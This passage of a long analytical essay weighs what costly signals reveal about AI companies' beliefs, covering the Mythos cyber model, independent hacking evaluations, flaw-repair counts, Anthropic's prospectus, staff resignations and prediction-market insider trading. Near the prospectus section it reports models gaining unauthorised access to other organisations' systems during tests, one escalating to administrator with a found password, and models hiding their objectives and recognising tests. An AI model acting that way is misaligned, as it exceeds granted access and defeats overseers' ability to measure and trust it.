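Anthropic later restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In November it was still offering the latest Mythos only to organisations it had vetted.

### What rival laboratories did

Google, which develops the Gemini models, joined Glasswing at the start. OpenAI wasn't among the launch partners, and released its own models instead:

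| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 5 | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted security workers |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits access to it |
| April 14 | OpenAI expands its programme and offers vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| About April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public, with guardrails |
| May 7 | OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has fewer guardrails, to vetted defenders |

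OpenAI may have imposed its restrictions because it had independently reached the same view of the danger, or because it saw how much attention Anthropic got and wanted some too. Constellation Research acknowledges in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) that "Anthropic envy" is a possible explanation, but thinks a more careful way of releasing risky models is emerging. Altman's conduct looks like copying, since NeuronFeed says he announced the restrictions on GPT-5.5-Cyber nine days after his remark about fear-based marketing.

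OpenAI didn't get the idea of vetting users from the Mythos launch. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) came out two months before Mythos and already described AI's hacking skills as a source of new risks. Anthropic's success may still have made OpenAI expand the programme sooner or publicise it more.

The restrictions are still weak evidence about Mythos. Suppose a rival would limit access to its own model 80% of the time if Anthropic's claim were true, and 60% of the time if it were hype, because limiting access attracts attention and has little downside. The likelihood ratio would be 80/60, or about 1.33, so someone who thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true would raise that only to 57%.

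GPT-5.5 itself is much better evidence. Developers take months to build such a model, so OpenAI can't have started it in response to an announcement 16 days earlier. GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at hacking, and better on some tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). It is much more believable that Anthropic reached this level when another company separately reached a similar one.

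The same fact also undermines Anthropic's expectation, reported by Axios, that it would have a lead of six to 18 months before anyone else released a comparable model. OpenAI also judged that it could release GPT-5.5 to the public with strict guardrails, so a well-informed rival evidently didn't think a model this capable had to be withheld. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models widely once it had better safeguards, and it soon did something similar with Fable.

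### How rivals copied OpenAI's reasoning models

Copying can be much better evidence when the copier has to pay to find out whether a method works. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. It kept the details of the training secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. A rival that wanted the same improvement had to work out the method and spend money testing it.

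Several companies quickly developed their own reasoning models. DeepSeek and Alibaba showed early versions in November 2024, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and xAI and Anthropic had reasoning models by the end of February.

These companies may at first have followed OpenAI blindly, like the managers in an information cascade, but each then trained a model and could measure the result. DeepSeek published an especially clear comparison, in which reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised one model's score on the same competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Outsiders could also test R1 on new problems. Each new reasoning model therefore added evidence, unlike the later decisions in a cascade.

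A company that spent months on the method and saw no improvement would probably have dropped it. If a rival has a 90% chance of releasing a reasoning model when the method works and a 10% chance when it doesn't, the release has a likelihood ratio of 9, compared with 1.33 for limiting access to a hacking model. A laboratory can announce a vetting programme without learning anything about its competitor's technology.

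### What independent tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview directly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos completed 73% of the expert-level tasks of this kind. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

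The harder test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but a later version of Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts (AISI).

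These simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. Mythos had access to the network from the start. There were also no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly protected systems but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The tests show no clear lead for Anthropic over OpenAI. In a later comparison on expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder. Both companies had improved substantially on their earlier models, with GPT-5.4 scoring 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 48.6%.

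### How many flaws people have fixed

Skill in a simulation is one thing, and finding thousands of important flaws in real software is another. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. By November 2 it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
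| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a less flattering count from Garrity's review, with 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported. Both repair counts come from Anthropic. Cornelißen explains that Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never replied to the report. Maintainers have therefore repaired between 4% and 12% of the flaws reported to them.

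That rate is low partly because the maintainers are busy. Human checking is also slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic has since sent thousands of reports without an independent check, often because maintainers asked for everything, and this leaves maintainers with more of the checking.

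The 94% confirmation rate in the table covers only the findings that outside firms have examined, which are a sixth of the total. It includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't think worth fixing. The totals also include some flaws found by Claude models other than Mythos.

The best-documented complaints come from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he stressed that the "a" in the title meant "singular one". Anthropic had presented five findings as confirmed, but after hours of checking, only one low-severity vulnerability was left, according to Cornelißen. In a later batch of 45 reports, Stenberg found that 41 described real problems, though trivial ones that no user had ever run into (daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Of the 34 published by early November, he judged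 that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Reports that are accurate about bugs can still exaggerate the danger. One analysis cited by Cornelißen found that Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Curl may be an unusually hard case, and one project can't show what Mythos found elsewhere. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes one that let an attacker forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a library that protects internet connections, and another that let an attacker run code on machines using the FreeBSD operating system. The 629 repairs are also good evidence, because the maintainers knew their own code, had little reason to help Anthropic's marketing, and still thought these flaws were worth some of their limited time.

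VulnCheck is more sceptical. By November 9, Garrity had traced 442 of the year's 93,450 publicly recorded vulnerabilities to Anthropic, or about 0.5%, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. He argues that these figures undermine the claims of danger. He has a fair point about the small share, but the low number of exploited flaws is weaker evidence, because Glasswing was meant to fix flaws before attackers could use them.

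The total had nearly doubled by early November, from about 48,000 for the whole of 2025. The 442 flaws credited to Anthropic are about 1% of the increase of about 45,000. Mythos's true share is probably larger, since partners may be credited for flaws they found in their own products. Garrity accepts that AI is effective at finding flaws, but adds that this is true of far more than one company's model. If AI explains much of the increase, the figures support what Anthropic said about AI in general more than what it implied about Mythos.

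### Which early reactions were informative

In April an outsider could have learned most from the organisations that had run the model. Glasswing's partners and AISI had good reason to believe Mythos was a real advance, and later tests and repairs support their view. The bank chiefs' meeting was a reasonable precaution, but it would have been just as reasonable if Mythos had been ordinary. Anyone who took the fall in security shares as a forecast for the industry would have been wrong.

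None of these reactions showed how short Anthropic's lead would be. Glasswing's partners could compare Mythos with the models already on sale, but not with the one OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI's staff could make that comparison, which may be part of why Altman was so dismissive. His remark sounded like something any rival would say, and it was a poor guide to whether Mythos could do what Anthropic said, but he knew better than almost anyone outside Anthropic that a comparable model would soon be released.

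## Whether AI companies and their staff act on their own warnings

In his remark about fear-based marketing, Altman implied that Anthropic didn't fully believe its own warnings, and others have said much the same about his predictions. He and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both expect AI to transform the economy and think it might do terrible harm, and people at their companies have seen models that nobody outside has seen. If the companies and their staff don't act as though these claims are true, outsiders have some reason to doubt them. But, as with Christiano's board seat, it is hard to say how someone who believed the claims would act.

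### OpenAI's video app and browser

In September 2025, OpenAI released Sora, an app for generating short videos from text and scrolling through other people's. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport took the app as a sign that the company no longer expected its technology to change the world soon. He argued that a company with that expectation wouldn't try to make quick money from advertisements next to fake videos of historical figures wrestling, or consider letting adults generate erotica with ChatGPT, as Altman had just suggested. Newport contrasted these plans with a 2021 essay in which Altman predicted that software would take over more and more of people's work.

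OpenAI soon also released a web browser, Atlas, and a user of the forum LessWrong asked why it was spending staff, computing power and managers' attention on such products. The discussion, *why is openai releasing products like sora and atlas*, suggested several reasons a company that believed in powerful AI might do so. Making realistic video requires a model of how the physical world behaves, which a more general AI might also need. A browser records AI carrying out tasks online, and those records could help train better agents. And if OpenAI was short of AI researchers rather than money, hiring other people to build apps wouldn't slow the research. Some users were closer to Newport's view. One thought that talk of powerful AI had become a story OpenAI told to promote an ordinary technology business, and another thought that progress was stalling.

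Altman's explanation was mostly about money. In a reply quoted in Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*, he wrote that OpenAI needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that almost all its research effort still went into artificial general intelligence. He would probably have written this whatever he believed, but the reasoning holds if the company has time to recover the computing power it uses on the app. Suppose an app takes 100 units of computing power to launch and earns enough to buy 10 units a month. The company is 40 units behind after six months, breaks even after ten, and is 260 units ahead after three years. A company that cared only about building very powerful AI should launch the app if it expected to need three more years, but not if it expected to need only six months.

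The launch is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI didn't expect to finish the job within a few months. It is much weaker evidence about the next five years, and most of the grand predictions cover at least that long.

Hedging makes believers and doubters even harder to tell apart. A company needs a business in case powerful AI doesn't arrive within five years, whether it puts the chance of arrival at 50% or 5%. If a believer would launch consumer apps 70% of the time and a doubter 90%, the likelihood ratio is 70/90, or 0.78. Someone who thought there was an even chance that OpenAI believed its own predictions should lower that only to 44% after seeing it launch Sora.

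Sora was an odd way to raise money, however. Newport pointed out that generating videos was so expensive that OpenAI limited subscribers on its $20-a-month plan to 50 low-resolution ones a month, while TikTok is free and pays its creators. An app that loses money can't fund research, but OpenAI may have hoped that costs would fall, and Sora was off to a good start, reaching a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

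### What OpenAI cut when computing power ran short

A company's choices reveal more about its beliefs when it can't do everything at once. During a shortage of computing power, OpenAI should protect research and give up products, even profitable ones, if it expects powerful AI soon, and should protect products at the expense of research if it has privately stopped believing that.

The shortage came within months. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which was using a lot of computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The closure ended a deal under which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invested $1 billion in it. In TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, Altman said that the company had to concentrate its computing power on a new generation of "automated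 researchers", among other things. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it didn't have enough computing power even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems (Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*).

These decisions fit the believer's account slightly better than Newport's. Sora's downloads had already fallen 45% by January, so a company with no interest in powerful AI might also have closed it. Axios also mentions growing competition from Anthropic and Google, and says OpenAI was prioritizing business products. Such products earn money whether or not they lead to automated researchers. OpenAI kept its browser and decided to combine it with ChatGPT and its coding tool in one desktop app, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Closing a popular and profitable product to free chips for research would have been much stronger evidence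 for the believer's account.

OpenAI has expanded its advertising since introducing it in ChatGPT in February 2026. By August 31 the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)). By October OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers, and The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes the business as a way to help cover the cost of AI. In early December, just after the Cyber Monday sales, the rate reached $3 billion a year, or about $3 for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questions whether that rate will last.

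Showing an advertisement takes far less computing power than making a video, so advertising can pay for research without competing with it for chips. A company that believed its own claims about AI and was short of both money and chips would keep the advertisements and drop the video app, as OpenAI did. Any sensible media company might do the same, even without that belief.

Later events count against the idea that OpenAI turned to apps because progress had stalled. In September 2026 the company briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and said it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best it had released (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Sora may have revealed something about OpenAI's priorities, but it was poor evidence of how the technology would progress.

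### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026 is an unusual test of the company's beliefs because investors rely on it when they decide whether to buy, and the company can be sued over it. According to The State of AI, talking about existential risk had long done Anthropic little harm and had even helped its business by making the company look responsible.

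Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement contained an important falsehood or was misleading because it left out an important fact. They generally don't have to prove intent to deceive, and they can recover up to the offering price. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026), so a serious falsehood in its prospectus could cost it tens of billions of dollars.

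A sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing made headlines for saying that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives the whole sentence, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others. The sentence covers only systems without appropriate safeguards. Strictly speaking, Anthropic told investors that some people are worried. Nobody could show that to be false, so the threat of a lawsuit adds very little weight to the warning.

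Anthropic's leaders have gone much further when speaking for themselves. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Hubinger's estimate for the next decade is over 10%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company plays down the danger quite a lot. The lack of such a figure in the prospectus is weak evidence that the executives don't mean what they say elsewhere. Lawyers would probably have removed a figure like 25% even if every director believed it, because it is a guess that nobody could defend in court.

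As with the prospectus's warning about insurance, lawyers would want the warning about extinction included however unlikely they thought extinction was. If they put the chance of some disaster at one in 1,000, and omitting the warning would add $5 billion to the resulting claims, then including it saves $5 million on average. One more paragraph among dozens of pages will deter hardly any investors.

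For the same reason, the length of Anthropic's list of risks is a poor measure of how worried the company is. The risk section of its filing has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, while SpaceX's fills 38 (Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). But the second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to the quantum computing company Quantinuum, and hardly anyone thinks quantum computers will cause human extinction.

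Anthropic's lawyers were probably worried less about extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, than about a smaller accident that lowered the share price and led shareholders to sue. If the prospectus had omitted the risk, those shareholders could have quoted Hubinger, who had published his estimate only weeks before the filing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would word such a risk the day after The Next Web and others had spread his remarks. If the warning is in the prospectus partly because staff had spoken out, it isn't independent confirmation of what they said.

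Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that the company lists its own public statements about danger as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation". He also observes that harms appear in the prospectus only as possible costs to Anthropic. Prospectuses normally work this way, so a large danger to everyone else could still get little space.

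The specific admissions are better evidence than the general warning, because they could be false and Anthropic would have preferred them to be. It told investors that:

- four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and one of them had used a password it found to become an administrator and change settings
- its best models could give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons
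- people had got around its safeguards before and might do so again
- its models had become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they behave might decline

Anthropic had already made some of this public, but a company that invented or inflated such accounts for publicity would be taking a considerable risk by repeating them to people who could sue. These accounts are good evidence that Anthropic's models sometimes misbehave and are hard to check, but not much evidence about extinction, which depends on what far more capable systems would do.

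### Promises to spend hundreds of billions

The prospectus also contains a very large costly signal, about AI's progress rather than its danger. According to Mills, Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing power, and some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion. Either figure is more than five times the $141 billion that, by his count, the company has raised. Managers who privately expected AI to level off would be reckless to sign such contracts, unless they thought they could renegotiate them later.

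Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", the company's term for getting AI to do the work of improving AI, and that the company says it will lose to rivals if it doesn't manage this. A company has less reason to build its plan around a far-fetched capability than to list a far-fetched danger among its risks, which it could do out of caution. Anthropic's investors would have a grievance if it turned out that nobody there thought the plan would work.

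Anthropic's conduct is good evidence that it expects AI to become far more capable. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic also believes the result could be catastrophic, because a company that didn't believe this would have signed the same contracts.

### Raising money while asking for a slowdown

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic published a blog post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided other developers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement (Bloomberg, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). Critics called such statements "doom marketing". In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading developers, including senior people at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Anthropic then sold its shares, and OpenAI is preparing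 to do the same.

Perhaps the companies are hypocrites who want credit for concern but not the expense of acting on it. They may not really believe in the danger, in which case the calls for a slowdown are advertising. Or they may believe in it and be stuck in a race that none of them can end alone, as the companies themselves usually explain it. The table gives one company's possible estimates of the risk of catastrophe:

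| What happens | If the company is no more careful than its rivals | If it is the most careful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone continues | 10% | 10% |
| This company alone stops | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Everyone slows down together | 2% | 2% |

In both columns, a sincere company would campaign for a joint slowdown. Half a percentage point, applied to eight billion people, is 40 million lives, so in the first column a company that took its own estimate seriously and put lives before profit would have to stop alone, even if that meant giving up a trillion-dollar business. The race is a good reason to continue only in the second column, where the company's absence would make things worse.

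The argument therefore depends on the company being more careful than whoever would replace it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, says Anthropic's staff argue this. It may be true of Anthropic, but it is also a convenient belief for anyone with shares in the company. If staff at several companies believe this about their own employer, most of them are wrong.

The steps companies take without waiting for their rivals are more informative. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models during security tests, though both are also said to be working on more powerful models. Such pauses are expensive, but a company that feared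 only lawsuits and bad publicity would also want to know why its models had broken into other people's computers, so both companies could have taken these steps without much fear of extinction.

Anthropic's older promises haven't constrained it much either. Its responsible scaling policy, first published in 2023, implied that it would pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces how the company loosened the policy. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and the rating group SaferAI cut its score from 2.2 to 1.9. Anthropic's valuation was rising throughout, so it isn't very significant that every change came at a higher valuation, a point the newsletter stresses. The original policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. One would expect such a clause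 equally from a company worried about a race and from one that wanted a way out.

A binding rule that slowed Anthropic as much as its rivals would be a much better test. If the race is what keeps Anthropic from slowing down, the company should support such a rule and accept the loss of income. If it opposed every specific rule while still praising slowdowns in general, it would be more likely that the company was hypocritical or did not believe its own warnings.

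### The researcher who left before his shares vested

Individual employees can act without waiting for a treaty. Coxon resigned publicly on September 7, 2026, after three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were gambling with people's lives and that neither was behaving responsibly. He thought staff at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, while staff at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to get there first.

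Anthropic's employees don't own any of their shares until they have worked there six months, so Coxon left two months too early to keep any (Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). The timing is more revealing than the resignation itself, because someone who disliked the job or wanted a rest would probably have waited for the shares. Suppose he was earning shares worth $50,000 a month. The first six months' worth would have become his all at once in November, so two more months of work would have brought him $300,000 on top of his salary.

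He still owns shares in OpenAI, which make the loss easier to bear. They also give him a stake in a competitor that might gain if customers lost trust in Anthropic. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, and the regulation he seems to want would hurt both companies, so he probably did not resign to raise the value of his OpenAI shares.

Critics have also suggested that Coxon's resignation was coordinated publicity. Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, publicly supported his claims within two days, and his post has had more than 115 million views. Giving up the shares also helped his message, since he could tell Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. But even if he planned all of this, he still lost the shares, and the most likely reason to give up so much money for an audience is that he had something he wanted people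 to hear. Coordination would matter more if the argument relied on the number of people making the claims. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked at the same company and saw much the same evidence, so their statements together are much weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

His sacrifice is strong evidence that he means what he says. Suppose 5% of researchers who were convinced of the danger would resign just before their shares vested, and 0.2% of other researchers would. A convinced researcher would then be 25 times as likely to resign, so his resignation would raise an observer's confidence in his sincerity from 50% to 96%.

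It is much weaker evidence that he is right. Suppose a researcher in his position would become convinced of the danger 60% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it weren't, because the question is hard and intelligent people disagree. As with the man who sells his house, the likelihood ratio for the danger itself can't exceed 60/40, or 1.5, however much he gives up. An observer who initially thought the danger 20% likely should raise that estimate to at most 27%.

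Even that is probably too generous, because people hear about the researchers who resign and not about those who stay. If 5,000 people work on the most advanced models, and one in 1,000 would resign in alarm each year even if there were no danger, five would resign every year. Nolan notes that such resignations have been fairly common for several years. An unusual increase would be better evidence than any single resignation, particularly if it followed the internal testing of a new model.

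Coxon also didn't disclose any hidden fact that would have made his departure more informative. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure would lead to. He also described models that recognise when someone is testing them, but the developers had already published evidence of that. Outsiders could therefore judge most of his reasons for themselves. Similar fears also predate these models. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, cited by Nolan, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad.

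### Kokotajlo's choice in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI, resigned in the spring of 2024. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though by his own account the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Press reports put their value at around $1.7 million. After the terms became public that May and caused an outcry, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the agreement, so Kokotajlo didn't lose his.

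The happy ending doesn't weaken the signal, because what matters is what he expected to lose when he made the decision. His refusal also meets Spence's condition unusually well. Someone with nothing bad to say about OpenAI could sign the agreement and give up almost nothing, while someone who thought the public needed a warning would be giving up the chance to provide it. Few people without serious criticisms would have risked most of their savings to keep the right to make them. (A few might have refused on principle, whatever they thought of the company.)

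Coxon's choice was less clear-cut, because he could have waited two months, collected his shares and then spoken freely. His haste suggests that he thought two months mattered, or that he couldn't bear to continue the work. Kokotajlo's refusal suggests that he had something to say about OpenAI's conduct. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached very powerful AI. Working there put him in a good position to judge its conduct, but gave him no such advantage in judging whether an AI would one day escape human control. Being willing to give up $1.7 million didn't make him better informed about that.

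### The staff who stay

Far more people have stayed than left, and some of those who stayed agree with Coxon. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI and isn't clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that developers have no reliable way to align their systems, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

Many of Anthropic's most senior people founded the company because they were already worried about AI. Their concern may therefore explain their seniority, which would weaken Marks's observation as evidence that knowing more about AI makes people worry. Senior people usually do know more, so a similar pattern would be stronger evidence at a company whose founders had started out unconcerned.

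How much staying reveals about a person's beliefs also depends on their job. Hubinger's job in alignment, like Christiano's board seat, is one that a worried expert might especially want. Staying is harder to justify for someone whose work makes the models more capable, because if they are right about the danger, they are adding to it. They can still argue that a careful company needs to lead, or that a colleague would do the work anyway. But if many such people rated the danger as highly as Hubinger does and never asked to move to safety work, it would be reasonable to wonder how firmly they believed it.

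### The staff who keep their shares

In February 2026, Anthropic was planning to let some employees sell shares to investors at a valuation of at least $350 billion (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026)). Staff reportedly sold fewer shares than the buyers wanted, which showed confidence in the company's growth. Most financial advisers would tell someone with nearly all their wealth in one young company to sell some of it, so employees who refused must have expected the price to rise a good deal. They may also have known things the buyers didn't, since Anthropic announced Mythos only two months later.

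They were right about the growth. By the end of May, investors valued the company at $965 billion. Employees also had ordinary reasons to wait, such as tax or the hope of a better price once the company went public.

Keeping the shares says very little about whether they thought AI was dangerous. Suppose an employee owns $1 million of shares and thinks that, if humanity survives, they are equally likely to triple in value or to halve. On average they would then be worth $1.75 million, while the cash from selling them would still be worth $1 million. Neither would be worth anything to her if AI killed everyone:

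| Her estimate of the risk of extinction | Average value if she keeps the shares | Average value if she sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $1.75 million | $1 million |
| 20% | $1.4 million | $0.8 million |
| 50% | $0.875 million | $0.5 million |

In every row, keeping the shares is worth 1.75 times as much as selling them. The risk cancels out of the comparison, much as it did in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky.

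An employee who thought AI was dangerous might sell her shares for either of two reasons. If she thought she had only a few years left to live, she might sell to enjoy the money or to give it to people working on the problem. She would also want to sell if she expected an alarming accident or a government ban to lower the share price while she was still alive. An employee who keeps all her shares therefore probably doesn't expect a visible crisis very soon, but she may still expect a disaster that comes later or without warning.

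Employees' share sales don't clearly show what they believe either. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, according to Platformer. Some may have doubted that the company was worth that much, but others probably wanted the cash for something like a house.

The reluctance of Anthropic's staff to sell makes Coxon's decision to give up shares more impressive. He left seven months after the planned sale, when the company was about to go public and its valuation had more than doubled, so he had good reason to expect the shares to be worth a great deal. If people inside the company had thought that AI was mostly hype, he would have expected the shares he gave up to be worth little.

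## Prediction markets and forecasters on AI progress

Staff at AI companies can reveal what they know by betting on prediction markets, as well as by resigning or selling their shares. On markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people bet on when a company will release its next model, and some who bet before recent launches seem to have already known the date. Other forecasters risk only a score or their reputation, but they answer questions about AI that no market could settle.

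### What a price of 85 cents means

On Polymarket, anyone can exchange $1, in a digital currency tied to the dollar, for a pair of shares in a question, one Yes and one No. Once the answer is known, the correct share pays $1 and the other pays nothing (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026, *Whether Is Not When*). The prices of the two shares therefore add up to about $1. If they added up to $1.05, traders could create pairs for $1, sell both shares and keep five cents each time.

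A trader who buys a share at price *p* and thinks it has a probability *q* of paying $1 expects to make *q* − *p*. Traders therefore buy whichever side they think is underpriced, which is why people read a price of 85 cents as a probability of 85%.

US prosecutors allege that a Google software engineer used confidential data to bet on who would be the most searched-for person of 2025. He staked $937,688 that it would not be Bianca Censori, Kanye West's wife, at an average implied probability of about 85%, according to Fortune (2026). At 85 cents each, that would buy about 1,103,000 No shares, which paid $1 each when she didn't come first, for a profit of about $165,000. If she had come first, he would have lost the whole stake. A trader who agreed with the market's 85% would expect only to break even, while one who had seen the answer could count on a profit of 15 cents a share.

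The 85% can't have been the chance that Censori would come first, although Fortune's wording suggests it was. "No" shares would then have cost 15 cents, and he would have made about $5.3 million, over four times what prosecutors say he made on all his bets.

Market prices are less reliable for estimating small chances of distant events. Suppose a contract on some AI disaster by the end of 2030 trades at 5 cents for Yes and 95 cents for No. Someone certain that the disaster won't happen can make about 5% by buying No, but she has to wait four years, so she earns only about 1.3% a year. A government bond pays more, so unless the platform pays interest, she won't buy No and push the Yes price down. A price of 5 cents could therefore mean that traders put the chance at 5%, 1%, or zero.

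### Bets placed just before AI launches

In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser in October 2025, 13 accounts with no trading history appeared on Polymarket and bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. The financial data company Unusual Whales found them, according to a Wired story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company has flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events since March 2023, across 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of Sora and GPT-5.

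In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, The Information reported. An account called AlphaRaccoon made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0 that November, according to Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*.

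Prosecutors later tied the AlphaRaccoon account to the Google engineer, and in May 2026 they charged him with fraud and money laundering over about $1.2 million in profits (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Their announcement doesn't mention Gemini. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). Google said he had found the search results with a tool available to all its employees (Allyn, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026), so a very large number of people could have placed such bets.

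OpenAI told staff in early 2026 that it had dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. It hasn't said who the person was or what they bet on. The dismissal is firmer evidence of insider trading than the suspicious accounts, because OpenAI could investigate its own employee, while outsiders can only look at patterns in the trades.

Those patterns can mislead. New accounts also appear when a rumour is going round, and nobody has published a count of how often a cluster of new accounts bet heavily on a launch that didn't happen. Unusual Whales flagged a bet that Sam Altman would return to OpenAI, placed two days after the board removed him in November 2023. The bet made over $16,000, but newspapers were already reporting talks about his return when it was placed. The 13 accounts that bet on the browser may also belong to far fewer than 13 people, because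 Polymarket lets one person open many accounts without proving who they are.

The broadest search for such trades, Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026), covers more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. It scored each account's trading in each market on the size, timing, direction and profitability of its bets. It flagged 210,718 cases, in which the traders won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million more than one would expect. The win rate is weak evidence of inside information, because people who buy at 85 cents should win 85% of the time without any, and a search that looks for profitable bets will find many winners. Mitts said in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* that the method is a statistical screen and doesn't show that any particular trader obtained information improperly. He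 also counts traders who built very detailed election models as informed, though building such models isn't cheating.

### Why insiders improve a price and damage the market

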